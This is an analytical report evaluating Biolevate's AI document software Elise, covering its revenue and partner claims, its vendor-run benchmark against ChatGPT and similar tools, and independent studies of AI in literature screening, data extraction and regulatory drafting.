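After a 20-fold rise in revenue, at least 95% of it is less than a year old. If most contracts run for a year, most of that revenue comes from customers who haven't yet had to decide whether to renew. A first purchase may reflect a good demonstration or a manager's instruction to try AI, whereas customers decide on renewal after using the software on their own documents. Biolevate's renewal rate in late 2027 will therefore be much better evidence of the software's usefulness than this year's growth.

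Biolevate also claims more than 12 enterprise customers "in production", meaning they use Elise for real work and not only in a trial. Its June press release named two customers, Sanofi and the scientific publisher Elsevier. A publisher probably uses the software quite differently from a drug maker, so the 12 may not all be writing regulatory documents. The number of regular users and finished documents at each customer would be more informative, because a customer could have five users or thousands.

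The revenue and customer figures are still the most credible that Biolevate has released. Before a Series A, investors normally examine the accounts and main contracts, and they often call customers. The investors would probably have found a badly inflated revenue figure, and they went on to invest €30 million. These checks are less likely to reveal inaccurate software, because a customer who is happy with Elise may not know that it missed a trial.

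### The named partners

Stanciuc reports that Biolevate lists Sanofi, "the regulators", NVIDIA and Microsoft as its partners. The relationships behind that word seem to be very different.

Sanofi is probably a paying customer, although the evidence is that Biolevate called it a customer in June 2026. Sanofi runs a start-up programme at Station F, the Paris campus that invested in Biolevate. It pays the start-ups' fees there for three to six months, takes no shares and offers them only a chance to become suppliers. There is no sign that Biolevate took part. The first cohort was due to start in June 2026, when Biolevate was already calling Sanofi a customer, so the programme is unlikely to be the basis for the claim.

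Biolevate has not published the length, value or scope of any contract with Sanofi, so the arrangement could be anything from one team's subscription to a company-wide licence. Much more is public about Sanofi's relationship with Owkin, another French AI company. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that Sanofi has taken a five-year licence for Owkin's K Pro platform and that the two will develop AI agents together. They have also had a €90 million collaboration since 2021, which at first focused on finding cancer drug targets and grouping patients.

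"The regulators" would be the most impressive partners on Biolevate's list, but the company names none. The claim could mean that a drug authority uses Elise to assess applications, which would make it a demanding customer, or only that one met the company to discuss its plans, which would not be an endorsement. Without the authority's name and a description of the work, the claim has no value as evidence. This should be easy to clear up, because European public bodies generally have to publish the award of larger contracts.

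Biolevate is mainly a user of NVIDIA's products. It uses NVIDIA's hardware and is building with the BioNeMo Agent Toolkit, a set of tools that lets AI agents run models for biology and chemistry. NVIDIA (2026) launched the toolkit on 23 June, two days before Biolevate's press release. The launch summary names seven adopters, including the drug maker Lilly and OpenAI but not Biolevate, and mentions "dozens others". Biolevate calls the work a collaboration in its own release, which quotes only Belafa and nobody from NVIDIA. The two companies' engineers may be working together, but nothing published suggests that NVIDIA pays for Elise or has tested it.

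Microsoft's role is the least clear. Biolevate has connected its product to SharePoint and Microsoft's cloud storage, which any software company can do without a special agreement. Microsoft also has a programme that gives start-ups credit for its cloud services. The word "partner" could refer to either of these, a sales agreement or a paid contract, and Biolevate does not appear to have explained which.

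### Patent applications

Biolevate's June release referred to "substantial, patented breakthroughs" in cancer, neurology and dermatology. In September, the company reported only patent applications, of which it had prepared seven and submitted two in Europe. "Patented" was therefore probably premature, unless Biolevate holds a granted patent that it left out of the September count. The June release gives no patent number to check.

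The two submitted applications will eventually become public. The European Patent Office normally publishes an application 18 months after the first filing, so one first filed in June 2026 would appear around December 2027. It also publishes a search report, which lists earlier work that might count against the invention's novelty. The five applications that Biolevate has prepared but not reported submitting in Europe may never become public. All seven concern therapeutic areas, so they relate to Biolevate's drug discovery work, not to how accurately Elise reads a study report.

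## Biolevate's own published test of its software

Biolevate has published one test of Elise with a described method, a 2025 article by Gobin and colleagues in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*. It compares Elise with ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and with Epsilon, Humata and SciSpace, three products made for reading research papers. The team tested the tools between October 2024 and January 2025, so the results are for software that was about 20 months old when Biolevate announced its Series A. The team used Elise 2.0, which was released in December 2024. Unless it had early access, the team tested Elise near the end of the testing period and may have tested some rivals a month or two earlier.

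### The questions and the marking

Every tool answered questions about the same nine articles. Two are the English and French versions of one report on birth defects in Alberta, so the test covers eight different studies. Only two are clinical trials, one in leukaemia and one in lymphoma. The rest include a systematic review of adolescents' mental health during the pandemic, laboratory work on tumours and a paper on a computing technique in chemistry. All nine are published articles, far shorter than the clinical study reports that drug makers want Elise to draft and check.

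For the extraction score, each tool had to find nine facts: the authors, sponsor, year, journal, DOI, product tested, type of study, disease and eligibility criteria. A person checked the answers and gave partial credit, so a tool that named one of three authors earned a third of a mark. For comprehension, each tool wrote eight short summaries, such as the study's objectives in two sentences or its risk of bias in one. Analysis covered the meaning of the results, the study's limitations, future prospects and three questions written for that article.

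Three human experts answered the comprehension and analysis questions without seeing the tools' answers, and agreed on reference answers. Three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 Preview, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then marked each tool out of 10 against those references.

The extraction questions are easier than they sound. Most of the nine facts are on an article's first page or in a library catalogue, and none is the kind of trial result that reviewers extract for a literature review. Only the 27 article-specific questions were likely to ask for such results.

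### Elise against ChatGPT

Elise scored 87.50% on extraction and ChatGPT scored 86.99%. The test had 81 marks, from nine questions on each of nine articles, so the gap is about 0.4 of a mark and is not statistically significant. Both tools lost roughly one mark in eight on fairly basic facts.

Elise did better than ChatGPT on the harder questions, scoring 8.23 out of 10 against 7.48 for comprehension and 7.98 against 7.10 for analysis. Gobin and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant, meaning that gaps this large would be unlikely if the tools were equally good. If the marking was fair, Elise had a modest advantage on these articles.

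Elise did not score highest on every measure. Its extraction score was 8.33 out of 10 on the English version of the Alberta report but 6.67 on the French version, a drop equivalent to missing one and a half more facts out of nine. ChatGPT scored 7.78 in English and 8.06 in French. One article is not enough to establish that Elise was weak in French, but a Paris company whose customers may submit dossiers to the Haute Autorité de Santé had good reason to test more. Elise's comprehension and analysis scores changed little between the languages. On the English version, Humata scored slightly higher than Elise for analysis, 8.06 against 7.92.

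### How the ECACT score widens the gap

Gobin and colleagues combine these results with two further marks in what they call the ECACT score. Compliance measures whether a tool kept to the document and followed instructions. Traceability measures whether it highlighted the passages behind its answers. Each of the five marks is out of 10, and the formula weights them to give a total out of 80:

ECACT = E + 1.5C + 2A + 1.5Comp + 2T

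Here E is extraction, C comprehension, A analysis, Comp compliance and T traceability. Elise's total is 72.06 and ChatGPT's is 41.62. The separate scores don't support the impression these totals give that Elise is far better at reading papers.

The article's text does not give the compliance and traceability marks as numbers, but they can be calculated. Elise's reading scores contribute 8.75 + (1.5 × 8.23) + (2 × 7.98), or 37.06 points, to its weighted total. The remaining 35 points are the most that compliance and traceability can add, so Elise must have received 10 for each. ChatGPT's reading scores contribute 34.12 points, which leaves 7.5 for compliance and traceability. Gobin and colleagues also publish a "global score", which equals the unweighted sum of the five marks. ChatGPT's is 28.28, of which compliance and traceability together account for 5. Only a 5 for compliance and a 0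 for traceability fit both totals.

The table gives the published reading scores, with extraction converted to a mark out of 10, and the two marks calculated in this way.

| Tool | Extraction | Comprehension | Analysis | Compliance (calculated) | Traceability (calculated) | Published ECACT total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elise | 8.75 | 8.23 | 7.98 | 10 | 10 | 72.06 |
| SciSpace | 4.91 | 7.43 | 7.10 | 10 | 10 | 64.09 |
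| Humata | 5.20 | 6.66 | 6.86 | 10 | 10 | 63.62 |
| Epsilon | 3.74 | 7.56 | 6.98 | 0 | 10 | 50.50 |
| ChatGPT | 8.70 | 7.48 | 7.10 | 5 | 0 | 41.62 |

Elise scored 30.44 points more than ChatGPT. Compliance and traceability account for 27.5 of those points, and the three reading scores for about 2.9. With source links that earned full marks, the same ChatGPT answers would have scored 61.62 in total. Full marks for compliance as well would have raised the total to 69.12 and put ChatGPT in second place.

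ChatGPT seems to have scored zero because it lacked a feature. Gobin and colleagues describe it as unable to cite or highlight passages and the other four tools as able to do both. Those four all received 10. It would be surprising if every link from four different products had led to a passage that supported the answer, so the score probably depends on whether a tool has links, not on how well those links support its answers.

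Regulatory documents depend on traceability, so there is a good argument for weighting it heavily. But that makes source links a requirement, which works badly as one part of a total score. A buyer who needs links would rule out any tool without them and then compare the others on accuracy. Adding traceability to accuracy can make a tool seem to read documents better just because it provides links.

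The compliance marks are also crude. Epsilon received 0 out of 10 because, according to Gobin and colleagues, it often broke the instructions and wrote too much. ChatGPT received 5, and the only breach they describe in detail is that it took the DOI from outside the document. They don't state who awarded the marks or how many answers each mark covers, but they accept that ECACT needs finer rating scales for both criteria.

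They defend the weights by saying that they tried others, including equal ones, and Elise always came first. Because Elise leads or ties on all five criteria, no set of positive weights could put another tool above it. The weights do determine the size of Elise's lead and ChatGPT's position. ChatGPT comes last under ECACT but second on the simple average of the three reading scores, with 7.76 against Elise's 8.32. Cutting the weights of compliance and traceability by 60% would lift ChatGPT above Epsilon.

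*ELEVATE-GenAI framework-based interim evaluation of a GenAI-enabled platform for literature screening* was presented in May 2026 at a conference of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. It reports performance, comprehensiveness and factuality separately instead of combining them into a single total. It also compares the software's exclusion decisions with the main reasons people gave for excluding the same papers. Reporting the comparison between Elise and ChatGPT this way would have shown a tie on extraction, a modest lead for Elise on the harder questions, and source links in only one of the two products.

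### A mix-up in the totals

The published totals for SciSpace, Humata and Epsilon do not match the extraction scores in the article's text, but they do fit the same three scores assigned to different tools. Humata's total requires an extraction score of 4.91, not 5.20, and SciSpace's requires 3.74, not 4.91. Epsilon's total fits a score of 5.20 instead of 3.74.

The text is probably right and the totals wrong, because the averages in one of the article's later charts match the text. Gobin and colleagues give averages across the three reading scores of 6.48 for SciSpace, 6.24 for Humata and 6.09 for Epsilon, which follow from the extraction scores in the table above. Using those extraction scores, the ECACT totals are 65.26 for SciSpace, 63.91 for Humata and 49.04 for Epsilon. The ranking and the totals for Elise and ChatGPT don't change.

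The paper also gives Humata's comprehension score as 7.46 in one sentence but 6.66 in the chart. The text describes the three weaker tools as generally scoring between 60% and 70% on extraction, but their averages run from 37% to 52%. It describes Elise and ChatGPT as consistently above 80%, although both fell below that on one version of the Alberta report. A statistical test supposedly found that the tools ranked the same on every criterion, yet Epsilon came last on extraction and second on comprehension.

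These errors do not overturn the main results, but they suggest that nobody checked the article very carefully. Two academics reviewed it, and the journal accepted it 45 days after submission. Gobin and colleagues say the full dataset, questions and scoring rules are in a public repository, which should allow an outsider to match the scores to the right tools. They deserve credit for this, since companies that publish comparisons often withhold the underlying answers.

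### Three difficult questions

The most persuasive evidence for Elise comes from three questions, probably among the 27 article-specific ones, that required reading a figure or a large table. Gobin and colleagues chose these three because the tools' answers differed sharply, so they show what Elise could do but not how often it succeeded.

One question was how many articles Jones, Mitra and Bhuiyan (2021) excluded from their mental health review, *Impact of COVID-19 on Mental Health in Adolescents*, for lacking full text. They started their final screening with 46 articles and kept 16. Their text and table give only the total of 30 exclusions, covering both articles that were themselves reviews and articles not available in full. The flow chart divides these into 18 reviews and 12 articles without full text. Elise correctly answered 12. ChatGPT, Epsilon and Humata answered 30. SciSpace replied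 that the exact number was not specified, but also suggested 30.

This is a good test because the wrong answer is easy to mistake for the right one. A tool that searches only the body text will find a sentence about excluded articles that contains the number 30, and a link to that sentence would look convincing. Elise had to use the flow chart and distinguish between its two boxes.

Another question was about the hazard ratio for teenagers in the lymphoma trial, which only Elise found. The answer was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.74), meaning that, at any given time, teenagers on the new treatment were about 69% less likely than those in the comparison group to see their disease worsen or to die. To find it, Elise had to match "teenagers" to the row for ages 12 to 17. The other four tools responded that the figure was not given. That failure is fairly safe, because a reviewer who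 gets no number will look for it, and it is less dangerous than confidently giving 30 in place of 12.

Elise was less accurate on the leukaemia survival curve described earlier, which comes from a British trial that added the drug rituximab to standard chemotherapy. Elise gave 40% and 50% instead of 37% and 44%. ChatGPT's answers, 21% and 30%, were much further off. Epsilon returned a discussion of several studies without a number, Humata returned a message that it could not answer, and SciSpace returned a request for curves from the appendix.

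The difference between the two groups usually matters more to a regulator or payer than either figure alone. In the expected answers, the rituximab group was 7 percentage points ahead after five years. The gap was 10 points in Elise's answers and 9 in ChatGPT's. ChatGPT came slightly closer, but only because its two errors were similar in size and in the same direction.

A careful reader could also have questioned Elise's 50% without looking at the curve. *Addition of four doses of rituximab to standard induction chemotherapy* (Marks, Kirkwood and colleagues, 2022) reports a median event-free survival of 38.8 months in the rituximab group. A survival curve reaches 50% at the median and can only stay level or fall after that, so it would have had to stay flat for about 21 months to still be at 50% at 60 months. The 44% that the experts expected fits the reported median much better.

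Elise may not have read the five-year figures from the curve. Marks and colleagues give three-year figures of 43.7% and 51.4% in their text, and someone who knew that the five-year figures had to be lower could round those down to 40% and 50%. Elise may well have used the image, and stated an appropriate margin of error either way, but a better test would ask for points that are hard to guess from the numbers in the text.

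### Language models as judges

Using language models to mark answers is cheap and consistent, and Gobin and colleagues argue that it avoids the subjectivity of human marking. But GPT-4o was both one of the systems tested and one of the judges, and a model may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own writing. o1 Preview was also on the panel, so two of the three judges marking OpenAI's product were OpenAI models.

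This flaw probably hurt Biolevate, because any favouritism by the two OpenAI models would have raised ChatGPT's scores and narrowed Elise's lead. Gobin and colleagues' chart shows that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave ChatGPT lower scores than the other two judges did on the one article used for a bias check. The team averaged all three judges' scores to limit the effect.

For that check, they replaced the tools' names with codes, shuffled the answers and had the judges mark them again. The scores barely changed, which is decent evidence that the judges were not favoring a famous name. But the check covers only the mental health review, and it is unclear whether the judges saw names while marking the other eight articles. Hiding names also would not remove any preference for a certain style, because the answers stay the same.

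The judges marked everything a second time without the experts' reference answers, using only the article. Every tool's score rose, but by very different amounts.

| Tool | Comprehension with reference answers | Comprehension without | Analysis with reference answers | Analysis without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elise | 8.23 | 8.42 | 7.98 | 8.13 |
| ChatGPT | 7.48 | 8.19 | 7.10 | 7.81 |
| Epsilon | 7.56 | 8.00 | 6.98 | 7.83 |
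| SciSpace | 7.43 | 7.76 | 7.10 | 7.52 |
| Humata | 6.66 | 6.82 | 6.86 | 6.87 |

Elise's lead over ChatGPT shrank from 0.75 to 0.23 for comprehension and from 0.88 to 0.32 for analysis, so roughly two-thirds of its lead depended on the reference answers.

Gobin and colleagues think the judges were too lenient without a reference, and mention that two of the judges were in effect grading their own output. Leniency is plausible, since a fluent summary can seem complete to a judge without a list of what the summary should contain. Favouritism explains less, because Epsilon's analysis score rose by 0.85, more than ChatGPT's. The OpenAI judges would have had to favour Epsilon too, perhaps because it also ran on an OpenAI model.

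The reference answers may also have favoured Elise. Gobin and colleagues call the three experts who wrote them independent but do not identify them or their employer. If the experts worked at Biolevate, they may have been used to how Elise summarises papers and written similarly, even without seeing its answers. Publishing the experts' names and employer would help readers judge this, but a second set of reference answers from a different group would be a better check.

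The small change in Elise's scores shows only that the judges rated it much the same with and without the references. Gobin and colleagues also treat the change as a sign that Elise's answers were close to the experts', but Humata's scores changed even less, and Humata had the lowest marks in both categories. In this comparison, the text also gives Elise's comprehension score with references as 8.32, apparently a misprint for 8.23, which makes the rise look like 0.10 instead of 0.19.

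Gobin and colleagues did not compare the judges' verdicts with people's. Elicit, which sells a rival tool for literature reviews, found that its language model judge agreed with manual verification 89% of the time when checking extracted data. If the other 11% of verdicts were random mistakes, a true difference of 10 percentage points in accuracy between two tools would appear as 7.8. Consistent mistakes, such as a bias towards longer answers, could create a difference where there was none. Gobin and colleagues could have distinguished random mistakes from consistent ones by asking their experts to mark a few dozen answers as well.

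Elicit's figure is of limited use for judging summaries because it concerns short facts, such as the number of participants in a study. Elicit also found that a judge was more trustworthy with both the reference answer and the full paper than with only one of them. Gobin and colleagues describe marking against the references and marking from the document as two separate evaluations, so they may not have used the better method of giving the judge both.

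### The parser comparison

Gobin and colleagues attribute Elise's success to its parser, Matsu. They compared it with three others using normalised edit distance, which measures how much one text has to change to become another:

distance = smallest number of edits ÷ length of the longer text

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Changing "412 patients" to "410 patients" takes one edit in 12 characters, a distance of about 0.08. The distance ranges from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones.

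Matsu scored 0.49, Megaparse 0.56, Unstructured 0.57 and Llama 0.62. Matsu's distance from the reference text was about 12% smaller than the next best parser's, but still large. If the longer of the two texts had 10,000 characters, correcting Matsu's output would have taken about 4,900 edits.

That does not mean Matsu got half the content wrong. A parser can need thousands of edits without losing any facts if it reads a page's two columns in a different order, keeps the running headers or marks tables with other symbols. A more serious error may add very little to the edit distance. Dropping the blank cell from the invented migraine table in the discussion of parsing would move two numbers to the wrong treatment groups, yet restoring the cell might take only two characters. A drug maker would learn more from the share of table cells that ended up in the right row and column.

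Gobin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was preliminary, and they do not report how many documents they used or of what kind. They claim that Elise also handles formulas and tables better, but the four published distances cover only text. They also did not test whether the parser caused Elise's higher scores, which they could have done by running Elise again with Megaparse in place of Matsu and asking the same questions. Their explanation is plausible because the flow chart and the hazard ratio both depended on keeping numbers attached to the right labels, but Elise's language model or its instructions could have been responsible.

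### Biolevate as author, examiner and contestant

All seven authors worked at Biolevate and declare this in the article, but their conflict-of-interest statement does not mention that two of them, Belafa and de Torcy, co-founded the company. The statistician was also a Biolevate employee. The authors report no outside funding and disclose that they used Elise for part of the literature review and to help draft and structure the article.

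Biolevate's staff picked the articles, the rivals, the questions, the judges and the weights. Employees can run a fair test, but so many choices leave room for unintentional bias. For example, people who know that their software is good at reading tables will tend to think of questions about tables. Gobin and colleagues do not state whether Biolevate had used any of the nine articles while developing Elise, which could have given it an advantage. They also appear to have asked each question only once, although a language model can answer the same question differently when asked again.

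The paper discusses its small sample more openly than its other limitations. It describes the test as a proof of concept, kept to nine articles so that each tool could be examined in detail. It says this limits how far the results apply, and calls for larger tests on independent data, in more languages and outside the life sciences. It also concludes that people still have to check the output of every tool, including Elise.

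Each question in the test concerned a single article that Elise had already received. Elise did not have to search for studies, screen abstracts, combine results from 40 trials or keep a long report consistent, and the test did not measure how long the work took. The test therefore does not support Biolevate's claim that literature reviews become 16 times faster, and it has no bearing on drafting clinical study reports.

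Biolevate does not appear to have published a larger study since, and no outside group seems to have repeated this one. An independent team could do a useful repetition with fairly little work. It could use the published questions and scoring rules with the current versions of the tools, choose perhaps 50 recent trial reports that no developer had seen, and replace the questions about authors and journals with ones about doses and outcomes. Most of the work would be experts writing the correct answers.

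## Tests by others of AI on literature reviews and regulatory documents

In 2025 and 2026, academic groups, drug makers and sellers of other tools published experiments in which AI screened studies, extracted their data or drafted regulatory documents. None tested Elise, but they give a fair idea of how well AI does this work and where it makes mistakes.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Researchers usually describe a screener, whether a person or a program, with two percentages:

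sensitivity = relevant studies kept ÷ all relevant studies

specificity = irrelevant studies rejected ÷ all irrelevant studies

Some papers call sensitivity "recall". Suppose a search returns 1,000 abstracts, of which 50 are relevant. A screener with 95% sensitivity keeps 47 or 48 of the 50. With 98% specificity, it also rejects 931 of the 950 irrelevant abstracts and keeps 19. The reviewers will soon discard those 19, but they would have to search more than 930 rejects to find the two or three relevant studies the screener missed.

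Precision is the share of the kept abstracts that are relevant, about 71% in this example. It depends heavily on how rare relevant studies are. If only five of the 1,000 abstracts were relevant, the same screener would still wrongly keep about 20, and its precision would fall to 19%. A buyer can therefore infer little about an ordinary search from high precision in a test with many relevant abstracts.

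### Screening abstracts

The most favourable results come from otto-SR, a system that screens studies, extracts their data and judges their risk of bias. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, by Cao, Arora, Cento and colleagues (2025), compares it with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 citations from five published reviews. The system had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, against 81.7% and 98.1% for the researchers. In the example above, otto-SR would miss one or two of the 50 relevant studies and the researchers would miss nine, while each would wrongly keep about 20.

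Another paper supports the human figure, which looks low. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* describes a test of six older language models on 23 reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation known for its rigorous reviews of medical evidence. On 800 abstracts, the best sensitivity was 100% for the models and 77.5% for people. The best precision was 92.7% for the models and 91.1% for people. The set was balanced, which normally means that about half the abstracts were relevant. If one model achieved both top scores, it wrongly kept about 8% of the irrelevant abstracts. At that rate, its precision would be about 40% in a search where one abstract in 20 is relevant.

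Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to repeat and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 citations. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and in the typical review it wrongly excluded none. Two people checked every discrepancy. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost significance. Most of the other experiments score software against a published review, so software that finds a study the review missed is marked wrong unless somebody checks again.

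The people who built otto-SR ran this test, and the abstract names no funder. UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site, describes otto-SR as a company's tool, so it is safest to treat the results as coming from a seller.

*AI-Assisted Systematic Review* (Sung, Altahsh and Garrison, 2026) reached a less favorable conclusion. The researchers had no product to sell, and their only funding was two summer studentships from the University of Alberta. They asked GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model from August 2025, to rank the abstracts for 25 Cochrane reviews from most to least likely to belong in the review. They had decided beforehand that a tool would be highly useful if it placed every eligible study in the top 500 abstracts or the top 15%, because reviewers could then skip most of the reading.

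GPT-5 ranked 79.4% of the 535 main trial reports in the top 15% of abstracts, so a reviewer who stopped there would have missed 110 reports. The lowest-ranked main report came below 89% of all the abstracts, and one supplementary publication, a category that includes protocols and subgroup analyses, came below 96%. Sung and colleagues could not explain why some eligible studies ranked so low, and concluded that people still need to read every abstract to find every study.

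That result is hard to reconcile with otto-SR's 96.7% sensitivity, and the age of the models does not explain the difference. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that otto-SR screened studies with GPT-4.1, which is older than GPT-5. But otto-SR could also read full papers, and its developers designed the process around decisions to include or exclude. Sung and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the abstracts, the inclusion criteria and one example of an included study, and their largest search had 39,132 abstracts to rank. The instructions and the steps around a model may therefore matter more than the choice of model. The two groups also used different reviews, and some reviews have much vaguer inclusion rules than others.

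A third experiment is closer to the work Biolevate sells for health technology assessment. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) repeated a review of the costs of advanced pancreatic cancer that another team had done entirely by hand. They work for the drug maker Astellas and the research consultancy Evidera. Neither company sells Nested Knowledge, the tool they tested, but Evidera is paid to carry out such reviews and so has an interest in how well the software does.

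Nested Knowledge's screening program was trained on 52 abstracts that people had already sorted, then screened the other 1,307 alongside a human screener. Its recall stayed between 82% and 87%, about the level of the human researchers in the otto-SR test. It kept 251 abstracts, of which staff later rejected 192. The people working alongside it presumably caught most of what it missed, since the final list had only four fewer abstracts than the 89 the human-only team kept.

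The next step was screening full papers. Nested Knowledge had no function for this at the time, so the team improvised one. They used the software to search for a passage meeting each inclusion criterion, and counted a paper as included only if it found one for every criterion. This method picked out only 17 of the 61 papers in the original review. The poor result applies to the improvised method, and the company has since changed the feature, but it shows the risk of using a tool for a task its makers did not design it for.

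### Extracting data

A missed study can skew a review's result even if every number taken from the other studies is correct. Suppose ten trials of equal size tested a migraine drug, which prevented 1.25 migraine days a month in eight of them and had no effect in the other two. The average is one day a month, but it rises to 1.25 if the screener misses the two trials that found no effect. The harm is greatest when the missing studies have something in common, such as disappointing results that were played down in their abstracts.

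A wrong number is at least on the page, where someone can compare it with the source. Its effect ranges from trivial to disastrous. If the reviewer enters 2.25 instead of 1.25 for one of the ten trials, the average moves from 1.0 to 1.1. Most reviews, however, give precise trials more weight, using

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

If the software makes one of ten trials look ten times as precise as it was, that trial would get 100 times its proper weight and supply 92% of the combined result.

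The otto-SR team also tested extraction, on 4,495 data points from 495 studies. The system was right 93.1% of the time and the human researchers 79.7%. Judges who didn't know the source of each answer settled disagreements to make the answer key. In a review with 480 numbers, like the one described earlier, these rates would produce about 33 errors for otto-SR and 97 for a person, which casts doubt on treating manual extraction as the gold standard.

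Nested Knowledge did much worse in the pancreatic cancer review. On average, 72.9% of the items it extracted from a paper were correct, 13.4% were wrong, 7.9% were missing and 5.3% were incomplete. It got no paper entirely right. Costs were wrong most often, about 25% of the time. They are hard to extract because one paper may report a cost per patient, per month and per hospital stay. People who prepare dossiers for payers need these figures. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues found no invented data, and every error was a misreading, a gap or the wrong item.

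Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025) also had difficulty with numbers in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*. After they adjusted their method, average accuracy reached 96.3%, comparable to manual extraction in an earlier study. They still concluded that the software could help a human reviewer extract items in words but could not replace people for numerical data. Elicit advertises 96% accuracy for extracting a study's methods, participants and treatments, but does not list the trial's results, which show whether a drug works.

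The studies' results differ somewhat on which tasks are easy. Nested Knowledge's lowest overall accuracy, 63%, was for basic study characteristics, which one might expect to be simple. Both the questions and the marking varied between studies. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues gave no credit for incomplete answers, and more generous marking would have raised their average by up to five points.

### Drafting an application to begin human trials

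AutoIND, a product of the American software company Weave, drafts part of the application a company needs before it can test a drug in people. Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, tried it on two applications that the drug maker Takeda had already written by hand and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. The software summarised the laboratory and animal studies for each application. It produced a complete first draft from 61 reports (18,870 pages) in 3.7 hours for one, and from 58 reports (11,425 pages) in 2.6 hours for the other. Takeda's experienced writers estimated that a person would need about 100 hours for each draft.

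One regulatory writer scored the drafts for seven qualities, and they averaged 69.6% for one application and 77.9% for the other. Nobody scored Takeda's own summaries on the same scale, so it is unclear how a person's first draft would have compared. Correctness was above 89% in every part of both applications, but in the toxicology summaries completeness was only 32% and 59%, and emphasis, meaning whether the important findings stood out, was 7% and 37%. The drafts were three to five times as long as documents by experts, yet 35% of the summaries lacked essential details of study design. They described buffer recipes and equipment at length and left out results from control groups.

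Eser and colleagues report no critical regulatory errors, but their own findings make this hard to accept. They defined such an error in advance as a misstatement or omission likely to change how a regulator interprets a drug's safety, effectiveness or compliance. One example they gave was a mistake about the NOAEL, the highest dose at which a study found no harmful effect, which helps determine the starting dose in people. The other was omitting the mandatory analysis that confirms the animals received the intended dose. Their detailed review found that the drafts omitted this analysis every time and that the software had assigned NOAELs to test-tube experiments, where the term makes no sense. Perhaps the assessor judged that none of these cases would have misled the FDA, but the paper does not explain why they didn't meet its definition.

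The review also found more ordinary mistakes. In the draft, a drug's effect began after 11 hours, but in the source it began after seven. The draft also reported a decrease as an increase, and described effects as growing with the dose when the data showed no such pattern. A human editor can correct all of these, but only by checking the source reports, which is slow when there are 18,870 pages.

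Takeda and Weave jointly funded the study, and Weave's employees own shares in the company, but they deserve credit for publishing so many of their product's faults. AutoIND ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already dated when the paper came out, so a current version would probably leave out less. The test does not cover clinical study reports, the main document that Biolevate and Orange want to automate. A study report draws on the statistical tables of a single trial instead of dozens of separate reports, so the software has less to sort through but many more figures to keep consistent.

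### How much time is left after checking

The studies reporting the largest savings did not count all of the human work. Two smaller experiments timed people working with and without AI. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (2025) introduced LEADS, a model built for medical papers. Two researchers each extracted data from 90 trial publications, seeing the model's answers half of the time. With those answers, they were right 85% of the time, compared with 80% without, and took 27% less time, even though they had to verify them.

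*Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (2025) reports a test of a system called TrialMind in which two participants picked the ten most promising citations from sets of 100. They worked 44% faster when TrialMind had already ranked the set, and their recall rose by 71% in relative terms (a rise from 35% to 60%, for example, would be that large). With two people in each experiment, one quick or careless participant could change the result substantially.

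| Tool | Comparison | Reported time | Human checking counted? | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADS | Researchers without AI | 83 seconds per item instead of 114 | Yes | Its developers |
| TrialMind | Participants without AI | 44% less for screening | Yes, people made the final choice | Its developers |
| otto-SR | An estimate of 12 work-years | Two days for 12 reviews | Unclear | Its developers |
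| AutoIND | An estimate of 100 hours | 3.7 and 2.6 hours | No | Its seller and a customer |

The two-day figure comes from a conference summary that Cao presented in May 2026. The 12 work-years looks like a general estimate of one year per review, not a record of how long these 12 took. It is also unclear whether the two days include the time people spent on the discrepancies, which could be considerable. If otto-SR wrongly keeps 2.1% of irrelevant citations, as it did in the screening test, people would have to reject about 3,000 of the 146,276. At three minutes each, that would take one person 150 hours, or about a month of full-time work, which would still be remarkably fast for 12 reviews.

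Eser and colleagues do not report how long a writer needs to turn AutoIND's draft into something Takeda could submit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person's draft needs 20 more hours of editing and the software's draft needs 70, because someone has to cut it to a third of its length and restore the missing analyses. The total time, including the first draft, would then fall from 120 hours to about 74, a saving of 39% compared with the 97% reported for the first draft alone. The reported timing also seems to exclude the work of a regulatory writer and an AI engineer, who adjusted the software's instructions beforehand using five reports from each application.

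When people checked the output, LEADS made extraction about 1.4 times faster and TrialMind made screening about 1.8 times faster. Both used models that are now old, and a better model would leave less to correct. But both gains are far below the 16 times that Biolevate claims, and the gap is about what one would expect if Biolevate's figure left out most of the checking.

### How often current models guess

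All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, has measured how the current ones behave when they do not know a fact. Its test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), asks difficult factual questions in fields that include health and law. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

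hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals to answer)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

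The formula ignores the questions a model got right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, it would get about five wrong and leave most of the other 37 unanswered. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply more correct answers, about 65, but also more wrong ones, about 17, because it guesses far more often.

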